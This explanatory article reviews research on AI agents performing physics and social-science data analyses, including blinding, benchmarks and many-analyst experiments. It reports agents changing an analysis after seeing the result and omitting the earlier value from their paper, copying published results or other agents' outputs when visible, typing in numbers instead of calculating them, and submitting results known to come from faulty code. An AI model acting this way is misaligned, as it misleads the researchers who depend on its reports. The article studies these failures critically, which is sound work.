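The correction might have biased the result towards the old simulation used to build it. The agent's average is 1.3% below that simulation's value, while its measured density is 9% to 18% above the predictions of newer simulation programs. The agent tested for this bias by rebuilding the correction to match each newer program, which moved the average by less than 0.7%. The bias is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the rebuilt corrections still relied on the same simulated detector.

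The reviewing agents caught an exaggerated claim in the first draft, where the agent had written that the data excluded the newer programs "at high significance". The reviewers traced this to an oversimplified treatment of uncertainties that rise and fall together, and the agent withdrew the claim. Moreno and colleagues present the result as a candidate for other physicists to verify.

### A Higgs result that changed after unblinding

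The agent's other closely examined result is a measurement of Higgs bosons decaying into two tau particles, which are like electrons but heavier. The signal strength is the measured rate of these decays divided by the rate theory predicts. When the agent first ran its analysis on all the data, it got 0.34 ± 1.20.

Part of the background came from pairs of top quarks. The agent had taken the expected number of these events from simulation, with an arbitrary uncertainty of 35%. A separate sample of events with signs of a bottom quark, most of which come from top quarks, allowed a better estimate. The agent had already measured the background in this sample but had not used the measurement in the fit. Once it did, the fitted top-quark background was about 35% below the simulation, and the signal strength rose to 1.20 ± 1.13.

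A small error in the background estimate can change the signal strength a lot. In an invented example, theory predicts 60 Higgs events and the detector records 1,000 events in total. A background estimate of 980 leaves 20 events for the Higgs, which gives a signal strength of 0.33. Lowering the estimate to 928 leaves 72 events and raises the signal strength to 1.2.

There is a good case that the late change was a proper repair. The agent measured the background using events outside the sample used to look for the Higgs, and a measurement is a better basis than an arbitrary range, whichever way it moves the result. Moreno and colleagues report both values. A rebuild of the final model in CMS's own statistical software gave matching results, which makes a coding error in the fit less likely but does not show whether the late change was justified.

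It was also the kind of change that blinding is meant to prevent. The weakness existed before unblinding, and neither the reviewing agents nor the person at the gate stopped it. The agent repaired it only after seeing a value well below the expected 1. If the first fit had returned 1.2, perhaps nobody would have questioned the arbitrary range. Analysts who recheck only surprising results bias their findings towards what they expected, even if every repair is sound.

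The repair is probably right, and it made little difference to the conclusion. The first value was only about half a standard deviation from the published one, and neither value establishes a signal. But the closer match after the change is poor evidence that the agent's method works, because the agent revised the method after seeing the result.

A reader of the agent's short paper on the measurement would not know about the change. The agent describes the top-quark measurement there as part of the method and gives only the value of 1.20. The earlier value appears in the researchers' own account. JFC requires human approval only once, before the agent analyses the full data, so this step offers no protection against later changes.

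### A test that approved every fit

The agent also made a mistake in checking its Higgs fits. In a goodness-of-fit test, a very low p-value suggests that the model is wrong, because the data differ from it by more than chance would explain. The agent's first version of the test was faulty and gave a p-value of about 0.99 for every fit. After the agent replaced it with a standard test, the main fit had a p-value of 0.065, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

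A series of near-perfect fits should have raised suspicion. When a model is correct, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so five independent fits would all have p-values of at least 0.99 about once in ten billion attempts. JFC automatically blocks only fits that are too poor. Running the test on a deliberately wrong model would have exposed the fault, because that model would also have passed.

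### Problems diagnosed but not repaired

The agent eventually corrected both of these Higgs problems, but it often left others uncorrected. Moreno and colleagues call "correct diagnosis but deferred treatment" the most characteristic feature of its work.

One example is the width of the Z boson, which physicists determine from how quickly the production rate falls as the beam energy moves away from the value where the rate peaks. The agent's event selection kept a different share of events away from the peak than at it, which made the curve look too narrow. The agent identified this cause but did not fully correct for it, so the final result is still 3.4 standard deviations too low.

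Some repairs would have required another analysis of similar size, which JFC can't make an agent do. JFC also limits the number of review rounds to prevent endless loops. The agent usually disclosed the remaining problems in its limitations section. That is much better than leaving them unreported, but a reader still has to work out whether a listed limitation undermines the main result. The reviews also missed some nonsensical figures, because the agents were poor at inspecting images.

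### How much of the method people supplied

JFC leaves more to the agent than earlier systems did. Its agent chooses the event selection, the background estimates and the statistical model. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) fixed the five steps of a Higgs analysis in advance, and the agent only wrote the code for each. In 219 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, data preparation succeeded just 58% of the time.

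But the agent makes those choices with a lot of guidance. JFC prescribes the phases, the software, the required tests and the standard sources of uncertainty, with reasons for including them. For the ALEPH analyses, the agent could also search a library of 575 papers, conference reports and theses from the experiment.

The prompts contain guidance too. Moreno and colleagues say that each prompt specifies only the goal and the location of the data, but the full Higgs prompt, printed in their appendix, includes instructions from someone who already knew where the analysis was likely to go wrong. It cites two CMS publications to follow loosely and specifies a separate category for one way of producing Higgs bosons. It also gives the data to use for estimating one background, sets the uncertainty on another at 10% to 15%, and includes a note that the public dataset lacks certain corrections.

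The agent worked autonomously between the prompt and the gate, but it did not devise the whole method by itself. Moreno and colleagues compare the guidance to what a research group gives a new student, which is a fair standard for a working tool. Still, the results provide little evidence of how an agent would perform in a field whose methods are less thoroughly documented.

### Tests with hidden answers

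One run per measurement also can't show how often JFC succeeds, and the agent could have known or looked up most of the published answers. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents ten tasks from four published CMS searches for new particles. The agents had to simulate a hypothetical particle and predict how many events it would produce in each range of a measured quantity. Each attempt was a single session of up to 2.5 hours, and the agents could not see the reference results.

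The error measure is d = √(Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σy²), where ŷ is the predicted count in each range and y is the published one. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a prediction of no events in any range scores 1. For comparison, a physicist supervised Claude Opus 4.7 through the same tasks. The model wrote most of the code, while the physicist chose the next step and judged whether the results made sense. Faroughy and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.33, the worst error in this baseline.

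On six of the ten tasks, no agent's average error over three attempts was that low. GPT-5.5 reached that accuracy on three tasks, and Opus 4.7, working alone, did so on two. The physicist's judgment evidently helped the baseline, but the physicist also had the advantage of being able to compare the results with the published values and look for the cause of any difference.

The agents were better at predicting the shape of a distribution than the total number of events. In one task, Opus 4.7 had an average shape error of 0.04 but predicted about twelve times too many events. A plot of the shape alone would have looked almost perfect. In another run, the same model found that its simulation treated an invisible particle as visible. It fixed the code, but the corrected simulation did not finish in time, and the agent submitted numbers from the faulty one.

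These agents had less time than JFC's and no team of reviewers, so their results don't contradict those of Moreno and colleagues. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from largely the same MIT group, is a harder test of newer models. An agent has up to 7.5 hours to develop an analysis on one simulated dataset. The researchers then freeze its code and run it on 10 to 40 hidden datasets with different true values, so an agent that always reports the known Higgs mass of 125 GeV will be wrong on a dataset where the mass is 115 GeV.

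The score also penalises wide error bars. For each hidden dataset, the main penalty is Δ = ln(σ/σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1), where σ is the agent's error bar, σ_ref is the expert's, and z is the agent's actual error divided by σ. The score is exp(−2Δ), with Δ averaged over the datasets. An agent with an accurate error bar twice as wide as the expert's would score about 25% on this part. An agent that claimed the expert's precision but typically missed by two error bars would score about 5%.

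Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert's score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. On one of the four tasks, six of Argon's sessions beat the expert. Results varied widely between attempts; on the Higgs mass task, for example, Opus 5.5 averaged 49% but reached 89% in its best session. The agents' error bars were too narrow far more often than too wide. These results fit the view in *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) that AI systems were still slightly worse than a competent human researcher in August 2026.

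Adding an expert's plan to the prompt did not improve the scores. Novák and colleagues have not yet tested a framework as detailed as JFC, so nobody knows how much its phases and reviews add.

Researchers can also require human review at every stage instead of at a single checkpoint. *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data* (2026) required people to review the numbers and plots from each stage of an analysis by OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The agent reproduced 39 published measurements of how often collisions produce a particle called the J/ψ. The ratio of its results to the published ones averaged 1.000, but individual results typically differed by about a fifth.

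## Re-analysis of 180 published studies

A claim in social science, such as "tutored pupils do better", is usually less precisely defined than a quantity in physics, such as the mass of the Z boson, so the analyst has many choices to make. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave an agent 180 published claims of this kind, along with data, and compared its results with the original ones.

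The studies appeared between 2009 and 2018 and cover psychology, economics and political science. The researchers stated each claim in one plain sentence that gave the direction of the effect (for example, that one condition raises an outcome compared with another) but not the statistical method. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, received the claim, the data and the full text of the paper, but not the original code. It had to commit to one analysis, write and run the code, and submit a test statistic and one of three conclusions: the same as the original study, no clear effect, or the opposite effect.

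The agent analysed each study from scratch five times. Holtdirk and colleagues averaged the five effect sizes and took the majority conclusion. They capped each run at $5, so the 900 runs of the main experiment cost at most $4,500. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

### Cohen's d and the two tolerances

One study measures its outcome in dollars and another in votes. To compare their effects, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In the school from the first section, d was about 1.9, which is very large for social science. If a larger school had 100 tutored pupils who averaged 53 marks and 100 untutored pupils who averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 10, d would be 0.3. That is a small effect in the usual classification, where 0.8 or more is large.

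Holtdirk and colleagues counted an effect size as recovered if it fell within 0.05 of the original. In the larger school, any difference from 2.5 to 3.5 marks would count. They also used a broader tolerance of 0.20, under which any difference from 1 to 5 marks would count.

These limits are the same for large and small effects. If the agent's d is 10% too high, an original value of 0.3 becomes 0.33 and passes the strict test, but an original value of 0.9 becomes 0.99 and fails. This may partly explain why the agent recovered 33% of small effects and only 16% of large ones. The broad tolerance is so wide for tiny effects that an agent that finds no effect still passes if the original d was 0.15.

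### The same conclusion with a different number

In 11 studies, none of the five runs produced a usable effect size. In the other 169, the agent reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, but its effect size was within 0.05 of the original in only 24% of studies and within 0.20 in 50%.

An agent can reach the same conclusion as a study but get a different effect size, d, without making a mistake. Researchers often report a t-statistic, which is the estimated difference divided by its standard error (how much the estimate would typically vary by chance). Holtdirk and colleagues calculated d from such statistics. For two equal groups, the usual conversion is roughly d = 2t/√n, where n is the total number of pupils.

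In the larger school, a plain comparison gives a standard error of 1.41 marks, so t is 2.12 and d is 0.30. Another analyst might adjust for last year's marks, which could reduce the unexplained spread from 10 marks to 7. The difference is still 3 marks, but its standard error falls to 0.99, so t rises to 3.03 and d to 0.43. Both analysts conclude that tutored pupils scored 3 marks higher, but the second result fails the strict test when compared with the first.

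The reverse can happen too. If the agent leaves out a few pupils and gets a d of 0.26, the effect size passes, but the p-value is about 0.07. If the agent treats 0.05 as a sharp threshold, it would report no clear effect.

The data can also make a match with the published result unlikely. For some studies, the original data were unavailable, so the agent received data from a replication, in which other researchers had tested the same question on new participants. Even a perfect analysis of these data would usually give a different effect size, and replications often find weaker effects. The agent recovered the original effect size less often in these studies.

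Some differences were errors. In nine runs, the agent used a test based on ranks and entered its result, 15, as if it were a different statistic, which produced a d of about 40,000. Holtdirk and colleagues reviewed every d above 10 and excluded 20 of the 6,300 runs across all their experiments. A similar error that changed d from 0.3 to 1.2 would have stayed in the average.

### People who re-analysed the same studies

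Human analysts had already re-analysed 82 of the 169 studies for a project called Multi100. Its report, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covers 100 studies, each with at least five analysts working independently. Of their individual re-analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no clear effect and 2% found the opposite. *Same Data, Different Results* (Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, 2026) attributes such differences to choices about data cleaning, variables and statistical models.

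| Result | Agent, 169 studies | Agent, 82 shared studies | People, 82 shared studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original | 80% | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 50% | 65% | 66% |

The human column has one combined result per study, so its figures differ from those for individual re-analyses. The agent leads by about ten studies on the strict measure but has no lead at the broader tolerance.

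The table doesn't show that the agent was the better analyst. The Multi100 analysts were free to choose any method they could defend, while the agent was instructed to follow the paper's methods section. So, as in the eye study, a better method than the original could have scored worse.

The measure of agreement on conclusions is also one-sided. The original conclusion in every study was that the claim was true, so a program that always answered "same conclusion" without opening the data would have scored 100%. The agent's score of 95% shows that it agreed with the papers more often than people did, but that is an advantage only if the papers were right.

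### Skill, anchoring or memory

The agent's high agreement could have several causes. It might be good at choosing and running an analysis. It might have anchored on the claim, starting from the expected answer and settling on an analysis that supported it. Or it might have memorised the studies during training, which ended years after all of them appeared.

Holtdirk and colleagues tested whether the model remembered the published results by giving it each paper's reference and claim, without the data, and asking what it knew about the result. The model reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers, and none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 of the original. The researchers also read the agent's reasoning and found no sign of copying. The model might still have absorbed something subtler in training, such as how researchers usually analyse a particular survey.

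Copying from the paper was another risk, because the full text included the published statistics. The prompt forbade it, and the researchers repeated the experiment with less text:

| Text the agent received | Within 0.05 | Within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 24% | 50% |
| Paper without its methods section | 24% | 52% |
| Abstract only | 22% | 46% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Since an abstract seldom gives the exact test statistic, copying can't account for much of the agreement. The result also suggests that the agent didn't match the original numbers by carefully following the published method, since it should then have done much worse without the methods section. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agent relied mainly on the claim and the structure of the data. Once it had found one plausible way to connect them, further detail made little difference.

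The plan supplied in the eye study helped the agent select the right eyes, but it stated exactly who was eligible, which many published methods sections do not. The re-analysis may also have underestimated the benefit of the methods section, because a description of the method can't recover numbers missing from the replication data.

The agent's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the original ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts' averages. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship. The pattern suggests that the agent stayed close to the kind of analysis used in the original studies. If the agent and the people had all been converging on one right answer in the data, their results should have resembled each other too.

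This evidence is weak, however. With 82 studies, a correlation of 0.11 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.32. A few extreme human estimates could also have distorted the averages, making them correlate poorly with almost any other measure.

Anchoring is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the agent always received the claim. Instructions to be supportive or sceptical changed the strict recovery rate by only four percentage points, but both versions of the prompt included the expected answer. The form the agent used to submit its conclusion also listed "same conclusion as original study" as the first option.

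Some evidence suggests that the agent did respond to the data. The published percentages imply that it reached the original conclusion in 95% of the 82 studies in the human comparison, but in only about two thirds of the other 87. Original data were available for most of the 82 and less often for the 87. An agent that endorsed every claim would have agreed equally often in both groups. The groups may differ in other ways too, but the lower rate is what we would expect if the agent reported weaker effects where the data contained them.

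Most plausibly, the agent usually chose the conventional analysis that the claim and the column names suggested, and the original studies had often used it too. Choosing that analysis takes skill, but it isn't the same as checking whether the analysis is right.

Other models gave similar results. GPT-5.5 recovered 34% of effect sizes to within 0.05, and GLM-5.1, a model with publicly downloadable weights, recovered 31%. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both succeeded or both failed on 85% of studies. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have matched on about 58%, so mostly the same studies were easy or hard for both models.

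### A test with the results hidden

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested agents on 48 economics and political science papers whose findings the agents did not know. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, had already confirmed that the original code reproduced the results. If an agent got a different number, it was therefore not because the published number was impossible to reproduce, although some data files were missing.

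A language model read each paper and wrote a description of its methods, including the variables, filters and equations, but not the findings. It also turned each table of results into an empty template with row and column labels. The agent received the description, the templates and the data, and had to write Python code to fill in the cells. It was not given the paper, the results or the original code.

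Hiding the results was sensible, because in early trials agents that could see them often copied them. Kohler and colleagues also searched the logs for forbidden files and had a second model look for results that an agent had typed into its code instead of calculating. The second check did not fully clear 42 of 335 runs, but those runs had lower grades on average than the others, so faked numbers are unlikely to have raised the scores.

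Most of the important cells contained regression coefficients. A coefficient estimates how much an outcome changes when one variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same, such as the marks gained per tutoring session. The researchers tested seven combinations of model and harness. The best, GPT-5.4 with a harness called OpenCode, matched the sign of the published coefficient, and so the direction of the association, in 91% of cases. The worst matched it in 75%, compared with 68% for answering "positive" every time.

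These percentages exclude coefficients that the agent failed to produce. The best combination produced 86% of all coefficients, so counting the missing ones as failures lowers its percentage from 91% to about 78%.

The best combination also placed over 80% of its coefficients inside the published 95% confidence interval, or within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. This test is lenient because the interval allows for chance differences between samples, while the agent had the original data and should have got the same number with the same method. If the published result is a gain of 3 marks with a standard error of 1.4, any answer from about 0.3 to 5.7 passes. On a stricter test, the best combination came within 2% of the published value for a little over 40% of the coefficients it produced.

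The agents in this experiment usually got the direction right without knowing the findings, which weakens the case that agents agree with papers only because they know the expected answer. But they had a detailed description of each analysis, including equations, so the experiment tested their ability to carry out a method, not to choose one. The percentages for the two studies are not directly comparable, since one counts individual coefficients and the other counts conclusions about whole claims.

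Memory again seems a minor factor. Two of the agents repeated the work on five papers published before the models' training data ended and five published afterwards, and did slightly better on the later ones. Ten papers are too few to rule out a small advantage from memory.

The harness made a large difference. Of all the combinations tested, GPT-5.4 with OpenCode had the best sign agreement, and GPT-5.4 with a simpler harness called mini-SWE-agent had the worst. In the first version of the paper, Kohler and colleagues reported an average cost of $7.54 per paper with OpenCode and $1.11 with mini-SWE-agent. With OpenCode, the agent read far more files and ran more code. The extra work may have improved the results, but the researchers did not vary the amount of work while keeping the harness the same.

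The agents' results varied more between runs than their grades suggest. Two agents each re-analysed 20 of the papers three times. Kohler and colleagues graded every table from A to F, and more than 80% of the tables stayed within one grade across the three runs. But in 25% to 32% of the comparisons between individual coefficients, the coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. A table's grade averages over many cells, so it can stay the same even when the coefficient that matters to a reader changes.

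### Dividing the errors between agent and paper

To find out why results differed, Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the agents' code with the original code and trace each discrepancy to a source. Most often, the paper's methods section had omitted or misdescribed something in the code. Errors by the agents were the second most common source. Other discrepancies came from missing data or from the model that had written the methods description.

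One paper, for example, did not explain which codes in its data indicated support for the Democrats. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 assumed A1 and A2, and its table got a D. GPT-5.4 with OpenCode correctly assumed A4 and A5, and got a B. The code ran normally in both cases. Both agents faced the same gap in the paper, so the number of errors blamed on a paper depends partly on how well the agent guesses.

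The sources assigned to the discrepancies are uncertain. People checked 53 of the discrepancies and confirmed 49 as real, but they agreed with the stated source for only 33 of those 49 and were unsure about ten more. Two people who checked the same 27 cases agreed on the source in only 13.

Kohler and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge 334 discrepancies that GPT-5.4 had already judged. The table shows the share each judge blamed on the agent, for all seven combinations together and for four of them.

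| Agent | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All seven combinations | 32.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenCode | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| GLM-5 with OpenCode | 39.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with mini-SWE-agent | 50.0% | 68.2% |

Overall, GPT-5.4 blamed the agent for a third of the discrepancies, and Claude blamed it for nearly half. Claude was stricter than GPT-5.4 with every combination except the one that ran on Claude. This could be a sign that Claude favoured its own work, but that combination had only 44 discrepancies. For two of the stronger combinations, both judges blamed the agent for less than a quarter of the discrepancies. With agents like these, a more complete methods section might prevent more errors than a better model would.

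## 150 agents given the same market data

Human analysts, like the agents that had to guess at unexplained survey codes, reach different results when a question leaves something open. In *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses on the same 720 million trade records from a European futures market. Each team estimated how much certain features of the market had changed per year. For market efficiency, the median estimate was a decline of 1.1% a year, but one team reported a rise of 74,491%.

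A standard error covers only the uncertainty that comes from chance in the data. Menkveld and colleagues use the term "nonstandard error" for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of analyst. They measure it by the interquartile range, which is the gap between the estimates one quarter and three quarters of the way up when all the estimates are ranked from lowest to highest. Extreme results such as 74,491% hardly affect this range.

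For market efficiency, the nonstandard error was 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error was 2.5 points, which corresponds to an interquartile range of about 3.4 points (1.35 × 2.5). The choice of analyst therefore mattered at least as much as chance in the data. Most teams underestimated how far their results would differ. The project took about 27 years of human work, which explains why such studies are rare.

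### The same experiment with agents

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated the design with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. The data had about 7 billion rows, covering every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. For each of six questions, an agent had to choose a measure, estimate its average yearly change and write up the result.

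The agents worked in isolation because in trial runs some had found and copied one another's output. The experiment, including two later rounds of revision, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

In the table, the spread is the interquartile range. The last column gives the share of the variance between agents that the main fork explains by itself.

| Question: did this change? | Median (% a year) | Spread (points) | Main fork | Variance explained |
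|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Keep or drop the sign of the measure | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realised spread (what a dealer keeps after the price moves) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
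| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

The agents agreed most closely where the prompt defined the measure precisely. All 150 found that the quoted spread had narrowed, and most of the remaining variation came from two ways of expressing the same decline. On four of the six questions, the dispersion of estimates across agents was more than three times the median agent's standard error.

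### Two correct answers about volume

The agents had to determine whether daily trading volume had changed, but their prompt did not specify a unit. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that volume fell about 4.6% a year.

Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by the price, so log(dollar volume) = log(shares) + log(price). The yearly trend in dollar volume is therefore the trend in shares traded plus the trend in price, or 6.1% = −4.6% + 10.7%. The two groups' results differ by the price trend, about 10.7% a year.

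Over ten years, a trend of that size nearly triples the price (e^1.07 ≈ 2.9). An earlier account of the pilot, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), attributes the gap to the fund's price roughly doubling, but a doubling would explain only about 7 points.

One group measured how much money changed hands and the other measured how many units did, and neither made a mistake. Within each group, the spread was at most 0.25 points. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader could not have told from the p-value in any one report that another reasonable measure gave a result in the opposite direction.

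The spread also depends on how evenly the agents divide. Forty per cent of them counted shares, so the 25th-percentile estimate came from one group and the 75th-percentile estimate came from the other. Gao and Xiao then gave the task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models. Thirty-four of them counted shares, and the spread fell to 1.7 points. The question was just as ambiguous, so a small spread may only show that the agents tend to make the same choice.

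### When the sign of a measure matters

The disagreement about efficiency was more complicated. In an efficient market, prices follow a random walk, so past price changes don't help predict the next one. Some agents tested this with autocorrelation, which is positive if a rise tends to precede another rise, negative if it tends to precede a fall, and zero for a random walk. Others used a variance ratio, which compares price movements over longer and shorter intervals.

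Agents that chose autocorrelation then had to decide whether to keep its sign. In an invented example, it is 0.03 on one day and −0.01 on the next, and some years later it is 0.04 and −0.04:

| Period | Average with signs | Average without signs |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Late | 0.00 | 0.04 |

In the pilot, the median trend was −0.6% a year for agents that kept the sign, which suggests the market moved closer to a random walk, and +1.6% for those that dropped it, which suggests it moved further away. Dropping the sign seems better for this question, because departures in opposite directions otherwise cancel out. A specialist might therefore reject keeping the sign, whereas the choice between dollars and shares depends on what the person wants to know.

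No single analytical choice explains much of the variation in efficiency. The agents that used autocorrelation formed tight clusters only after Gao and Xiao sorted them by both their treatment of signs and the length of the interval between prices.

### Peer review and imitation

In the next stage, two AI reviewers, one on each Claude model, scored every report and criticised its methods. The agents then revised their work, and 42% changed a measure. Each agent had received different criticisms, and across the six questions, 28% of estimates moved towards the median while 36% moved away from it.

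Each agent then read the five highest-scoring reports and revised its own again. The table shows the spread in percentage points at each stage.

| Question | Working alone | After AI review | After reading five top reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
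| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The top reports had a much stronger effect than the reviews, but they did not produce agreement on every question. Gao and Xiao report that the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but this figure covers only agents using the same kind of measure and leaves out the groups that diverged. The overall spread narrowed on three questions, stayed the same on volume and widened on two.

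The clearest evidence that the agents imitated the reports is how they changed their measure of volume. Two of the five reports they read measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Afterwards, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, the agents should mostly have moved in the same direction.

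Price impact is harder to interpret. Four of the five reports measured how far the price moved after each trade, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used a different measure, the Amihud ratio, switched to this one. The estimates would look the same whether those agents found the method better or simply followed the majority.

Most agents that had measured market efficiency with autocorrelation copied the top reports and switched to the variance ratio, which created a new disagreement. Some kept the sign of the ratio's deviation from a random walk and found a rise of about 5.5% a year, while others dropped the sign and found almost no change.

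After 150 agents have read the same five reports, their mistakes are no longer independent. Their agreement may add little to the evidence in those reports, and an error in all five could spread to all the agents. The choice of reports also depended on AI reviewers, which may favour methods that their own models tend to use. The spread in the human teams' results fell by 47% over their feedback stages, which included reading the five best papers, so some of their agreement may also have come from imitation.

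Using several models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Taxi* (2026), four models from three companies judged whether 2,737 warnings from a code-scanning tool were real. All four were wrong about 574 of them, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. Roughly half of the shared errors came from one code repository whose reference labels look doubtful. Excluding that repository, all four were still wrong about 309 warnings, compared with an expected 65. Some warnings are harder to judge than others, which could by itself make errors coincide.

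### Narrow methods and stable preferences

All 150 agents in the pilot estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend. None averaged the relative change from one period to the next, which 58% of the human teams had done. The instructions may have encouraged the straight-line approach by asking for an average yearly change in percentage points. The human teams also worked on a different market, and only the efficiency question was the same.

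In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) made a closer comparison by giving GPT-5.2 the same hypotheses and instructions as the human teams. Confidentiality rules prevented the model from seeing the data, so it wrote code from a description of it, and the code ran on the researchers' computer. To analyse efficiency, every run of the model used a trend line, compared with 36% of human teams. None of the runs removed or limited outliers, though about a third of the teams did.

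The difference between agents and humans was less consistent in the results than in the choices. According to Huang and colleagues, the agents' reported estimates had a narrower spread than the human estimates on three of the six questions, the same spread on one and a wider one on two. O'Donovan (2026), in discussion slides for *AI "Errors"*, adds that repeated runs of one model are more like one person working on different days than like 164 different teams. Some narrowing is therefore to be expected.

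Covering fewer methods isn't always a weakness. Huang and colleagues found that compounding average daily relative changes into a yearly figure creates a bias, and that some human choices led to absurdly large declines. The agents avoided that method, but the experiment doesn't show whether they recognised the bias.

Agents running on different models also tended to choose different measures. In the pilot, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured market efficiency with autocorrelation, while all the Opus agents used the variance ratio. 80% of the Opus agents measured volume in dollars, compared with half of the Sonnet agents and almost none of the Codex agents.

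A majority vote can make a model's preference for one measure look like a finding. If Opus measures volume in dollars 80% of the time, the majority of five independent runs will do so about 94% of the time and report that volume rose. Five runs of the Codex models would almost always count shares instead. An Opus user and a Codex user could therefore get opposite answers even if neither told the model what to find.

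### Listing the forks before running them

A multiverse analysis runs many defensible specifications and reports how the conclusion varies. One way to find those specifications is to collect them from many separate agent runs, as in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) and *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026). But most of the 150 agents in the pilot repeated one another's choices. Gao and Xiao therefore designed a procedure in which one agent lists the forks of a published study and other agents test them:

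1. An agent records the study's main claim, and a person checks this record. Another agent then reproduces the published estimates from the original data.
2. A third agent lists every choice a competent researcher would face, including options it suspects are wrong. It found between 138 and 266 options per study.
3. A separate agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. An option must measure what the study claims to measure, suit the study's design and not duplicate another option. This agent also chooses the significance test before anyone has seen the new estimates.
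4. Another agent combines the valid options for the four to eight most important choices into a grid, usually of 100 to 250 specifications, and runs them all with a fixed script.
5. A reviewer agent checks the script against the list of options and recalculates some of the results. The run can't continue until the serious errors have been fixed or rebutted.
6. The last two agents compare the results with what the study's authors wrote about each choice and produce a report whose numbers come directly from the scripts.

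Rating the options first serves the same purpose as blinding in physics, since the agent can't reject a method because of its result. The code review also helped, in one case by catching a placebo test that the real effect had contaminated. Such a test is meant to show what happens when there is no effect, and the output of this one would have looked plausible.

The procedure produces two main percentages. The first is the share of specifications whose results point in the published direction. The second, the survival rate, is the share whose results point in that direction and have a p-value below 0.05. In the school example from the first section, all three ways of handling pupil P04's data favoured tutoring, but only two gave significant results, so the first percentage would be 100% and the survival rate 67%.

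### Ten published studies

Gao and Xiao applied the procedure to ten studies from a leading management journal, using Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, at a median cost of $56 per study. They then repeated the work with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which built its own list of forks and its own grid. Studies D and F have two rows because each contained two main analyses. A dash means the rerun gave no separate figure.

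| Study | Specifications | Published direction | Survival | Survival in the GPT-5.6 Sol rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | – |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | – |
| F, second analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | 0% |
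| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 0% |

The procedure reproduced all ten sets of published estimates, so the low survival rates don't come from a failure to repeat the original analyses. The estimates usually kept the published direction but were often no longer statistically significant.

Study C examined a treatment that whole areas received together, but its significance test treated smaller units within those areas as more independent than they were. Similarly, if a school assigned tutoring by class, 200 pupils in four classes would provide much less independent evidence than 200 pupils assigned individually. Correcting for this raised the p-value of the study's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15, although the estimated effect hardly shrank in most specifications.

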